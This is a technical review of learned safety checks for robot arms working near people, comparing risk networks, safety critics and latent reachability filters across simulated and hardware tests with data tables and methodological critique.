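In the human scene, a simulated person stands next to the table that carries the robot arm. The person's hands move to randomly chosen points, and the evaluator receives the positions and movements of the person's arms but not the next target. In the first tests, the task policy chose its actions at random, as an untrained policy does. Without an evaluator, the robot arm collided after 3.4 seconds on average. Only 21 per cent of these collisions involved the person, and in the rest the robot arm hit the table or itself.

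With the background simulation, the average time to a collision depended on N:

| Evasive steps simulated (N) | Time covered by these steps (s) | Time to collision (s) | Time to collision if the person's motion is known (s) | Computing time as a share of real time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62.9 | 700.6 | 205 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 72.3 | over 2,000 | 474 |
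| 30 | 3.0 | 64.5 | over 2,000 | 673 |

When N is 0 or 1, the check finds most collisions too late for the arm to avoid them, because the arm needs 2.9 steps on average to stop.

Kiemel and colleagues also tried plain braking as the backup policy, and it did worse than the trained evasive policy on both time to collision and the share of proposed actions replaced. With braking, the time to collision was 31.9 seconds, and every collision involved the person, because a stopped arm stays where the person may reach next. Braking replaced 7.1 per cent of the proposed actions, compared with 4.5 per cent for the evasive policy at N = 20.

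### Why looking further ahead stops helping

If the simulator predicts the person's movement correctly, a longer simulation finds more collisions in time. If it does not, the simulated and real hands may still be close together after half a second but on opposite sides of the table after three. The last part of a long simulation is then a poor guide to the danger, because it may miss a real collision or report one that would never happen. The differences between 62.9, 72.3 and 64.5 seconds are small, and Kiemel and colleagues give no error ranges for them, so the apparent peak at N = 20 could be chance.

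A single simulation also reduces the probability of a collision to a yes or no. If an action, followed by evasion, leads to a collision in 20 per cent of the person's possible movements, one simulation passes the action 80 per cent of the time. Running ten simulations with independent versions of the person's movement, and rejecting the action after any collision, would pass it only 11 per cent of the time. Kiemel suggests running many simulations in this way, but notes that this takes more computation.

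Even one simulation was too slow on the study's desktop processor. It took 474 per cent of real time, so checking a 0.1-second action takes nearly half a second.

### Fifty collisions an hour

A collision every 72.3 seconds is about 50 an hour, or one for every 720 or so actions. At N = 20, 13 per cent of the collisions did not involve the person, which leaves about 43 an hour that did.

This figure comes from a stress test and does not forecast collisions in use, because no one would deploy a robot that moves at random beside a person. The test shows how well the evaluator handles the bad actions of an untrained policy, which matters if the robot has to learn on real hardware. The simulated person also constantly reaches into the workspace and never makes room for the arm. The study counts every collision equally, so the figure is not an injury rate.

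Other features of the test make the result look better than it would be in practice. The evaluator received the exact position and speed of the person's arms, and every run began in a state from which the backup policy could evade safely for three seconds. The training results also show that a random policy is not necessarily the most dangerous one.

### Training a network on labelled rollouts

A risk network replaces the simulation with an estimate learned in advance. To create its training data, the researchers put the simulated arm and its surroundings in a random state, executed one random action and ran the backup policy for 20 steps (a simulated run of a policy is called a rollout). They labelled the example 1 if a collision occurred at any point and 0 if not. The network then learned to predict the label from these examples, a method called supervised learning.

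The labels are all 0 or 1, but the network can output any value in between. For an example with label c and predicted risk r, the training loss is

L = −[w · c · log r + (1 − c) · log(1 − r)]

where w is the weight given to collisions. If similar situations lead to a collision in a fraction p of rollouts, the average loss is lowest at

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1, this equals p, so the network learns the probability of a collision. It therefore accounts for many possible movements of the person, while a background simulation uses only one.

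Kiemel calls the output a probability of a safety violation, but he gave collisions a higher weight because missing one is worse than a false alarm. He also selected them more often during training. Both steps raise the output. With a weight of 5, for example, a true risk of 5 per cent gives an output of 21 per cent. *DUGM-R* (2026), on a later risk network for mobile robots, also uses class weights and treats the result as an uncalibrated score. Such a score can still rank actions by risk, but a threshold of 0.2 does not mean the robot accepts a 20 per cent chance of a collision.

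The network made the method fast enough for real-time use. In the human scene, generating the motion took about 18 per cent of real time, regardless of how many steps the training rollouts covered.

### Scoring the action or the next state

Kiemel and colleagues compared several inputs for the network. One version received the current state and the proposed action, so it had to learn how the action would move the arm. Another received a forecast of the next state. This second input makes the network's task simpler because software can calculate the arm's next posture from the proposed action, but it requires a separate forecast of the person's movement.

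The forecast next state gave the longest time to collision for a given share of replaced actions, both in the human scene and in the study's other two scenes, where balls flew at the arm or a model space station and asteroid circled it. But the researchers assumed exact forecasts of the moving obstacles, so the result is a best case for this version. In the human scene, the second-best version calculated the arm's next posture and left the person where they were. This may have worked because a person's hand moves only a short way in a tenth of a second.

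A version that scored only the current state did much worse. It ignores the proposed action, so it tends to raise the alarm only once the arm is already in danger.

### Time to collision against intervention rate

Kiemel and colleagues compared the versions by varying the risk threshold and plotting the average time to a collision against the share of actions that the evaluator replaced. Both measures are needed because an evaluator that replaces every action may avoid the person for hours, but the robot does no work. In one demonstration, an arm that acted at random for 1,000 seconds explored most of its workspace when the evaluator replaced 14 per cent of its actions, but only a small part when it replaced 68 per cent.

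The curve starts at about three seconds to collision, when the evaluator replaces no actions, and ends at the backup policy's own time to collision, when that policy is always in control. The curve levels off in the ball scene, where the backup policy lasts only 85 seconds because the balls can reach every part of the workspace. Near the simulated person, the backup policy can last for more than 11 hours, so there is far more to gain from a better evaluator. The measured curves for the human scene cover replacement rates of about 5 to 8 per cent and rise steeply within that range.

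The curve is easy to measure because nobody has to judge whether each intervention was necessary, so it also doesn't distinguish needless interventions from useful ones. An average time also doesn't show how soon the first collision may come. If collisions occur at a constant rate with an average interval of 191 seconds, the chance of one in the first minute is about 27 per cent.

### Reaching and basketball

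The researchers then trained task policies with the risk network in place. In the reaching task, the arm had to touch as many randomly placed points as possible. In the basketball task, it had to drop or throw balls into moving hoops. These are the results for the human scene:

| Task and network input | Actions replaced before training (%) | Actions replaced after training (%) | Points or baskets per second | Time to collision (s) |
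|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, state and action | 6.5 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 96 |
| Reaching, forecast next state | 6.5 | 12.7 | 0.70 | 114 |
| Reaching, state and action | 7.5 | 16.3 | 0.49 | 191 |
| Reaching, forecast next state | 7.5 | 16.8 | 0.63 | 139 |
| Basketball, state and action | not given | not given | 1.19 | over 20,000 |

The reaching policies collided between 19 and 38 times an hour, while the untrained basketball policy, which acted at random with a risk network in place, collided once in 1,258 seconds. The two tasks may have used different thresholds, but training on the reaching task does not seem to have made the arm safer. The evaluator also replaced a growing share of the arm's actions. A plausible reason is that the reward drew the arm to points near the person's hands, while random actions were not directed there. The trained policy may also have learned actions whose risk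 the network underestimated, because the network was trained only on examples with random states and random first actions.

In basketball, training instead raised the time to collision to more than 20,000 seconds. The arm can throw from a distance, so it may have had less need to enter the person's space. That is still only about five and a half hours per collision, whereas performance level d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is rough because not every collision would be dangerous, but these tests are still far from providing the evidence that a safety function needs.

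The study also compared the risk network with a method that solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a safe action. In a simplified version of the space scene, with random actions, the optimisation method collided after 35.6 seconds and changed 12.3 per cent of actions, while the risk network lasted 855.2 seconds and changed 7.1 per cent. The optimisation method searches for an action that is safe now, without ensuring that a safe one will exist at the next step. After training, the relative gap was smaller, with the optimisation method lasting 2,217 seconds and the risk network 4,325.

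### The simulated person and the real robot

The simulated person does not react to the robot arm. Only the person's arms move, so the tests do not include leaning over the table or walking past it. Tests with real people are possible. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) evaluated a shield with a backup action on driving tasks, with both simulated people and 18 real users.

Kiemel and colleagues ran their method on a real KUKA iiwa arm, using the space scene. The station and asteroid were simulated and moved exactly as during training, and no person took part. The trial shows that the method can control a real arm in real time and switch to evasion when a simulated obstacle blocks the way. It does not test whether cameras could locate a person well enough, and the researchers list sensor uncertainty as future work.

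Kiemel states that the method gives no strict guarantee when obstacles move. He describes one way to obtain a strict guarantee, which is to end each backup manoeuvre with the arm stopped in an area that no obstacle enters. This also requires the obstacles to move predictably, which excludes people.

To reduce interventions, he suggests drawing a new action when the evaluator rejects the first. However, each draw is another chance for an imperfect network to accept a harmful action. If the network wrongly passes 2 per cent of harmful actions and its errors are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance that it will pass at least one of ten harmful candidates.

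### Later risk predictors

Later systems apply the same kind of supervised learning to other robots and richer inputs. *SafeLoop* (2026) presents a predictor that uses camera images, the robot's joint readings, the instruction and the proposed action. *CoFreeVLA* (2026) covers a two-armed robot and supplements the yes-or-no label with the smallest distance during the planned movement and the time until the first collision. The distance label lets training distinguish a plan that misses by 5 millimetres from one that misses by 50 centimetres. It measures the distance between the two arms or between an arm and a held object, not between the robot and a person.

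*DUGM-R* runs the fully trained task policy for 50,000 episodes without a fallback and trains a network to predict whether continuing would end in a collision. Kiemel's network instead predicts whether the robot would collide if it began to evade after the next step. If the arm is moving towards a hand but could still turn away easily, the *DUGM-R* score is high and Kiemel's is low. The *DUGM-R* predictor can therefore trigger needless interventions, and if its threshold is too high, it can also react too late for the robot to escape. Its predictions also depend on the task policy, so developers have to retrain the network when that policy changes.

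Kiemel's score depends instead on the backup policy, which stays fixed and can serve several tasks. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that trains the task and backup policies together. The shield can permit more actions as the backup policy gets better at escaping. In a system like Kiemel's, any such improvement would make the old collision labels outdated.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) combines simulated rollouts with a trained risk network. A trained model predicts how the scene would develop after each candidate action, using a compressed internal representation instead of full physics. A second network then estimates the risk from that prediction.

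*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests whether a task policy's own confidence reveals danger, which would make a separate predictor unnecessary. The robots follow spoken or written directions through buildings. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen risky decision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. At positions where the robot had not already got stuck, scores from the policies' outputs had AUROCs of 0.478 to 0.645, compared with 0.714 to 0.851 for scores from depth measurements.

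All trained predictors need examples of failure. *WAtcher* (2026) generates them by altering a robot's planned movements, for instance by speeding them up or lowering the gripper into the table. It labels each example by the outcome, not by the type of alteration. Of the 25,434 examples, 7,392 (29 per cent) were risky.

Risky actions are far rarer in real work than in test sets, so a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose a predictor detects 95 per cent of risky actions and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless ones. About 89 per cent of its alarms are correct in a test set where 29 per cent of actions are risky, but only about 2 per cent are correct if one action in 1,000 is risky.

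Developers can collect examples of collisions by letting a real gripper hit a table, but they cannot stage thousands of hard collisions with a person. The predictor has to learn those cases from a simulated person, so its estimates can be only as realistic as the simulated person's movements.

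## Safety critics that learn risk from experience

A safety critic learns from single steps, whereas Kiemel's risk network learns from completed runs, so a simulator has to play out each of its examples before they can be labeled. Each of the critic's training records holds a state, an action, the next state and a label for whether the robot broke a safety limit. The critic learns from these records to estimate the discounted chance of a future violation after a given action. The records can come from a real robot, from several policies, or from runs stopped partway.

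### The risk recursion

The score of an action depends on the score of the action that follows it:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s violates the safety limit and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. E is the average over possible next states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A violation ends the episode, so a violating state scores 1 and the second term drops out. In any other state, the score is γ times the average score one step later.

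Suppose the cup-clearing arm moves towards the person's hand and touches it five steps later, and γ is 0.8. Contact scores 1, and the five steps before it, counting backwards, score 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. The first update after the collision raises only the score of the last step before contact. The next update uses that score to raise the score of the step before it, and after enough updates the score of the first step rises too. If the policy turns the arm away at the last moment in half of all runs, the earlier scores halve, and the first action scores 0.16.

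A real robot has too many states for a table of scores, so a neural network estimates the scores. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, using a slowly updated copy of the network to compute the right-hand side. The network therefore learns partly from its own estimates, and an error in one score can spread to the scores of earlier steps.

The discount makes the score hard to read as a probability. A certain collision five steps away scores 0.33 if γ is 0.8 and 0.95 if γ is 0.99. With γ at 0.8, a score of 0.33 could also mean a 41 per cent chance of a collision at the next step. A threshold of 0.3 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing γ. With γ at 1, the score would be the probability of ever breaking the limit. But an imperfect policy that runs for long enough will almost certainly break it, so nearly every action would score close to 1.

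### Two designs from 2020

Two papers from 2020 set the pattern for later safety critics. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a critic on an easy task where failures did no harm, then used it to screen actions while the robot learned a harder task. At each step, the system drew several actions from the policy, discarded those whose risk the critic scored above a threshold, and chose among the rest. If none were left, it took the action with the lowest score, which usually steadied the robot but delayed the task.

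Their default settings were a threshold of 0.1 and a γ of 0.7. With these settings, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.12, so the system blocks the action, but one that is seven steps away scores 0.08, so the system allows it. They tuned both numbers on the easy task because testing values on the harder one would have caused the failures they wanted to avoid.

All the tests were in simulation. In a navigation task with lava pits on both sides of a narrow bridge, the agent fell into the lava 1 per cent of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. A robot hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but a policy without screening became better at rotating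 the cube.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a separate recovery policy as the fallback. When the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy, which has learned to lower the critic's score, acts instead. The training record then links the outcome to the proposed action rather than the one the robot carried out, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes a risky action. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

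In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In one, a robot had to pull a block out from among others without knocking any over. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical research robot, which had to steer the tip of an instrument around printed obstacles using camera images. Over three training runs per method, Recovery RL achieved three times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

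In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but the recovery policy either took over too late or was not good enough to prevent the violation. In the two block-pulling tasks, a recovery planner that used a learned model of the robot's motion did much better than a recovery policy without one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the system could alert a human supervisor instead.

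### A fast reflex for contact tasks

Both designs check an action once, before it starts. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) argues that the risk can rise during the movement, for example because of sensor noise or an unexpected obstacle. Its system splits each action into many small steps, and the critic scores each step using the latest measurements. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the action and the recovery policy takes over. The paper compares this to a spinal reflex, which acts without waiting for the brain.

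In the main test, a robot arm moved a peg through a maze by touch, without a camera. The peg could touch the walls, but a contact force above 30 newtons counted as a violation. The critic received the position, speed, force and torque at the end of the arm. The policy chose the direction of movement and the arm's stiffness.

| Average over 12 training runs | Successes, Bresa | Successes, one check per action | Violations, Bresa | Violations, one check per action |
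|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated navigation, 120 episodes | 61.75 | 12.50 | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| Simulated contact maze, 500 episodes | 81.6 | 10.5 | 165.6 | 271.1 |

In the contact maze, the arm still exceeded the force limit in about a third of its training episodes. After training, the best of the 12 policies succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated runs and exceeded the force limit in two of them. Zhang and colleagues trained that policy further and ran it on a real Franka arm ten times, with added obstacles and someone disturbing the arm. All ten runs succeeded without a violation, but ten runs are too few to show that violations are rare.

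The reflex reacts only to immediate danger. With the maze settings, a γ of 0.675 and a threshold of 0.45, a violation that is certain to happen triggers the reflex from two small steps away but not from three. This can work for a compliant arm that presses against a fixed wall. An arm that needs tenths of a second to stop would usually need an earlier warning near a moving hand.

### A guardrail for a frozen policy

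A company that buys a robot may have no access to the training of its policy. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) address this case by leaving the policy unchanged and adding a critic that checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

One safety critic has two outputs. The first estimates the discounted chance of a collision. The second adds up a graded cost, which rises when the robot is near an obstacle, is heading towards it, or will soon come within a warning distance. The graded cost lets the critic learn from near misses, as do the margin-based values used in reachability analysis.

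The guardrail then accepts the action, corrects it or hands control to a recovery policy. In the maze navigation task, the rule works as follows:

1. If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, accept the action.
2. If the collision score is at least 0.50 and the obstacle is very close, let the recovery policy take over.
3. If the collision score is at least 0.40, look for a similar action with a lower score. Do the same if the score is at least 0.30 and the graded cost is high, or if the critic's two networks disagree by at least 0.30.
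4. In all other cases, accept the action.

In the third case, the guardrail uses the corrected action only if it lowers the collision score by at least 0.0005. This is a tiny improvement, and a correction that lowers the score from 0.4500 to 0.4495 would pass. If the search finds no action that meets this threshold, the robot carries out the original one, even though the critic has flagged it. A shield such as SARA shield would instead reject the action and fall back on a verified stop.

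Chen and Nan compared the guardrail with the unprotected policy and with their own implementation of Recovery RL, all in simulation:

| Task | Collisions, unprotected (% of episodes) | Collisions, Recovery RL (%) | Collisions, guardrail (%) | Task success, unprotected and with guardrail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7 | 40.7 | 29.0 | 94.0 and 94.3 |
| Large maze | 65.3 | 69.0 | 41.3 | 82.0 and 81.3 |
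| Arm reaching between plates | 70 | not tested | 0 | 100 and 100 |
| Arm moving an object past a wall | 94.0 | 6.0 or 97.3 | 13.3 | 90.0 and 95.3 |

The two figures for Recovery RL in the last row come from the same trained model with different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, the arm seldom collided but never completed the task, while at 0.8 it succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes but collided in almost all of them. Small corrections seem to avoid part of this trade-off. In the wall task, the arm avoided collisions in 108 of 150 episodes with the recovery policy alone and in 130 with corrections added. Task success was the same.

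The zero in the third row warrants some caution. Chen and Nan count a collision when the arm comes within 20 millimetres of a plate, but they report an average minimum clearance of 13.2 millimetres for the 100 episodes without collisions, so the two figures cannot refer to the same distance. They also pretrained this critic with a γ of 0.5. An accurate score therefore cannot exceed 0.5 before a collision, but the recovery policy takes over only at 0.80. If later training kept the same γ, only an overestimate could trigger the takeover before a collision. The results for each arm task come from a single training run.

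The first step of the rule accepts any action that moves the robot away from the nearest obstacle. This relies on the obstacles standing still, as they do in all these tasks. If a person's hand follows the arm faster than the arm retreats, the guardrail would accept the action without checking it, and the hand and arm could collide.

### Too few collisions to learn from

A competent policy seldom collides, so c is 0 in nearly all of its records, and a critic that scored every action zero would fit them almost perfectly. The usual remedy is to pretrain the critic on data collected specifically to include collisions. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this for the navigation tasks by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In the block task, Recovery RL performed much worse without pretraining, but freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining reduced performance much less.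 Recovery RL needed only about 1,000 recorded steps to perform well.

Zhang and colleagues also had to rebalance their data. For the navigation task, they discarded harmless steps until violations made up 5 per cent of the remaining 100,000. Chen and Nan gave collisions 20 times the weight of other examples when they trained the maze critic further. Such rebalancing helps the network learn but inflates its scores, as in Kiemel's risk network, and the recursion can pass the excess on to earlier steps.

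### Unfamiliar actions and underestimated risk

A critic can also fail on actions that are missing from its data. Zhang and colleagues found this when they moved the critic into the fast control loop, where it had to score much smaller movements than before. Pretraining equally on actions of all sizes gave a poor critic, so they had to add many more small ones. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that screened policies stay below the chosen failure threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pretraining data cover every state and action the robot meets later. They do not claim that their experiments meet these assumptions.

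Underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it, because it leads the system to accept an unsafe action. Searching for a low score also favours underestimates: if a system scores 100 candidate actions and picks the lowest, it is likely to pick one whose risk the network has underestimated. Chen and Nan's guardrail can have a similar problem when it adjusts an action step by step to lower the score. CAST avoids this problem by certifying actions before its critic ranks them.

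One remedy is to make the critic overestimate risk on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add this term to the training loss:

α · (average score of recorded actions − average score of the policy's actions)

Training minimises the loss, which raises the scores of actions the policy would currently choose and lowers the scores of actions already in the data. The two effects roughly cancel for familiar actions, while unfamiliar ones end up with higher scores. The constant α sets the strength of this effect. In five simulated tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods.

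The critic overestimates risk on average over the policy's actions, so it can still underestimate the risk of a single action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance of failure after each policy update. One term of the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the bound is useful only if each update changes the policy very little. They acknowledge that a critic without earlier data cannot avoid all failures, because it has to experience some before it can predict them.

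Another remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a warning. Chen and Nan train two, use the higher collision score, and look for a correction when the two scores differ widely. They do not test what either measure contributes. Srinivasan and colleagues had fewer failures with their single critic than with a rival method that used ten critics, but the ten estimated reward rather than risk. These papers therefore provide little evidence for ensembles of safety critics. Networks trained on the same records can also agree on a wrong score if none of the records shows the danger.

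### Scores that depend on the policy

The next action a′ in the recursion comes from a particular policy, so the score applies only to that policy. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that data from early training can make a critic too pessimistic, because a careful action looks dangerous if a nearly random policy followed it with reckless ones. They therefore trained the critic mainly on recent runs whose actions it had already screened.

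Data from a well-protected robot can cause the opposite error. Suppose the arm often heads for the person's hand and the recovery policy pulls it back every time. The data then show many approaches and no collisions, so the critic learns that approaching is safe. This is correct as long as the same recovery policy steps in at the same point. But as the risk scores fall, the system intervenes later, possibly too late. Chen and Nan, who describe this problem, kept old collisions in the training data by drawing 20 to 25 per cent of each batch from the original recordings, but they did not measure whether this prevents the critic from underestimating risk.

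### How researchers check a critic

Most of these papers count successes and violations for the whole system, and two of them divide successes by violations. That ratio can improve for reasons unrelated to safety. In Bresa's contact maze, it rose from 0.04 to 0.49, mostly because there were nearly eight times as many successes, while violations fell by only 39 per cent. Whole-system counts also don't show whether a good result came from the critic or the recovery policy.

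Precision and recall on held-out collisions would test the critic itself. Precision is the share of flagged actions that would have led to a violation, so needless interventions lower it. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the critic flags, so false acceptances lower it. Once the system has replaced a flagged action, nobody can observe what that action would have done. A simulator can show this by saving the state and running forward from it twice, once with the original action and once with the replacement. Chen and Nan used saved states to start whole episodes from the same point, but left comparing single interventions to future work.

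A calibration curve compares the critic's scores with outcomes for groups of actions that have similar scores. Because the scores are discounted, the tester must discount the outcomes too. Suppose 100 actions score about 0.30 with a discount factor γ of 0.8, and 40 of them lead to a collision two steps later. The discounted outcome is 0.40 × 0.64, or about 0.26, so the critic slightly overestimates the risk. Comparing 0.30 with the undiscounted collision rate of 0.40 would wrongly suggest that the critic underestimates it.

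Srinivasan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Chen and Nan report no calibration curve and no precision or recall, and neither does the main paper on Recovery RL. Its finding that the recovery policy was usually active when violations happened comes closest to a measure of recall. These are the measures and settings in each work:

| Work | Main safety measure | Tested on | People involved |
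|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Failure rate while learning | Simulation | None |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Successes per violation | Simulation and a surgical robot | None |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Failure rate while learning | Simulation | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Successes, violations and their ratio | Simulation and a robot arm | Someone disturbed the arm |
| Chen and Nan | Collision rate and collision-free success | Simulation | None |

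In the Bresa trial, a person pushed a stick against the moving arm, which tests whether the system copes with an unexpected force. The critic had no information about the person's position, and it had learned about excessive force from collisions with walls and loose spheres in a simulated maze.

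## Reachability values learned from camera images

Most safety critics learn only from whether a violation happened. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, instead uses the distance to a violation. It gives each state a safety value equal to the smallest safety margin the robot would have from then on if it acted as safely as possible. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid a failure.

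The calculation needs a margin function l(s), which is negative in failed states and zero or positive in all others. For the cup-clearing arm, l might be the gap between gripper and hand minus a required clearance of 5 centimetres. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The smallest margin occurs either now or later, and the robot chooses the action that keeps the later one as large as possible. Always choosing that action gives the robot its fallback, called the safety policy.

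A computer can solve this equation on a grid of states if there are few state variables. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that the exact solution marks out the largest possible safe set and recommend grid methods for small systems with known equations of motion. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 50 points per variable, a car with a position and a heading needs 125,000 points, while a seven-joint arm with joint angles and speeds needs about 6 × 10²³. For larger systems, researchers train a network by reinforcement learning on a discounted version:

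Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The discount factor γ ensures that the equation has a single solution.

### The smallest margin compared with a sum of penalties

Suppose the arm can take a direct route or a slow route past the person's hand, and on either route it holds still after three steps. A conventional reward might subtract one point for each step where the margin is below 5 centimetres.

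| Invented example | Margin now (cm) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Penalty points | Smallest margin (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 20 | −2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | −2 |
| Slow route | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The direct route breaks the clearance limit once. It ranks above the slow route under the sum of penalties but below it under the safety value, because a wide margin later cannot make up for a violation. A ten-point penalty for each violation would make the slow route rank higher under the sum too, but a slow route with 11 steps near the hand would again rank below the direct one.

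Discounting weakens this property. With γ at 0.9, the direct route scores 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0.2 centimetres, which is positive even though the violation is certain. With γ at 0.99, it scores −1.8. Setting the threshold somewhat above zero helps with this, and also with numerical errors and delays.

Unlike a safety critic's score, the safety value does not depend on the task policy, so one value can serve several policies.

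### A world model in place of a simulator

A formula can easily describe the gap between two objects, but not the moment when sweets start to slide out of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, deal with such failures by learning both the margin and the robot's surroundings from camera images. Their method, Latent Safety Filters, works as follows:

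1. Developers record the robot making many different movements and train a world model on the images and actions. Its encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, which is a long list of numbers. Its transition model predicts the next latent state after an action.
2. They label the images that show a failure and train a classifier on the latent states. Its output is negative for failures and positive otherwise, and it serves as l.
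3. They train the safety value and the safety policy inside the world model, so the robot causes no further real failures.
4. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the candidate action. If the value of that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy acts.

The value should turn negative once a failure becomes unavoidable, even if the failure is not yet visible for the classifier to detect. In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked over two blocks. The value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they lay flat.

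### Checking the value against a known solution

Nakamura and colleagues measured the errors of the learned value on a problem small enough to solve on a grid. A simulated car drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. They trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random steering and compared two learned filters with the grid solution. One filter received the car's exact position and heading, and the other received a camera image and the heading.

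| Input to the filter | Unsafe states accepted (%) | Safe states rejected (%) | Safe starts from which the car avoided the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and heading | 5.0 | 1.0 | 246 of 250 |
| Camera image and heading | 1.4 | 2.7 | 240 of 250 |

The image-based filter was slightly more cautious and made fewer false acceptances. However, its safety policy hit the obstacle from 10 starting states where the exact solution would have avoided it.

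The value also depends on which actions the training data contain. When the researchers removed all right turns from the data, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error makes the filter too cautious, but if the world model's training data lack a particular kind of failure, the filter can instead classify unsafe states as safe.

### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

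In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The task policy came from DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that learns with a world model, and its reward included a penalty for toppling a block. The researchers also trained a safety critic of the kind that Srinivasan and colleagues introduced, using the same world model and failure classifier. Each version made 50 attempts:

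| Method | Safe lifts (%) | Red block toppled (%) | Unfinished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The filter still let the arm topple a block in 10 of 50 attempts. Its advantage over the critic with the looser threshold is only four attempts, which could be chance. Halving the critic's threshold had a more striking effect, leaving most attempts unfinished. The comparison includes only one threshold for the reachability filter, so it does not show whether that filter is less sensitive to its threshold than the critic is.

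The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,300 movements for the world model, of which 1,000 were random, 150 lifted the bag safely and 150 spilled sweets. They then ran the filter 15 times a second with two task policies. One policy had learned from careful demonstrations. The other had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrators who had secretly sealed the opening.

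Without the filter, the badly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts and often lost about 85 per cent of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The well-trained policy dropped one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter. The filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control, blocking a sharp pull on the closed end but allowing a lift by the open end.

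The filter worked with Skittles bags in new colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms. The M&Ms bags are stiffer, and the sweets have different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags because they looked similar, but the transition model could not predict how they would move.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

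Counting spills leaves out whether the robot still did its job. A later study by the same group, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that switching to the safety policy prevented spills but often stopped the robot from lifting the bag at all. Their filter, LatentCBF, looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

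where z is the latent state, a_safe is the safety policy's action, ε is a small allowance for error, and α is a number below 1. This is a control barrier condition for a robot that acts in discrete steps. If the safest action scores 0.45, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85, any action that scores at least 0.39 passes.

The original value function works poorly for this search. Its classifier learned from yes-or-no labels, so its output jumps at the edge of failure and hardly changes elsewhere. As a result, most actions get similar scores until failure is close. LatentCBF adds a training penalty that makes the margin change gradually. It also trains the value function on movements from both the safety policy and the task policy, because a safety policy that never grasps the bag produces no data on dragging it.

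The filter samples thousands of actions and scores them directly from the current latent state. On one graphics processor, it handled 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds. Predicting each action's next latent state before scoring it took 115 milliseconds for 30 actions, and the processor ran out of memory at 50 actions.

The researchers ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions, for a total of 60 per method:

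| Method | Spilled (%) | Did not lift the bag (%) | Lifted safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF without the smoothing penalty | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 20 | 80 |

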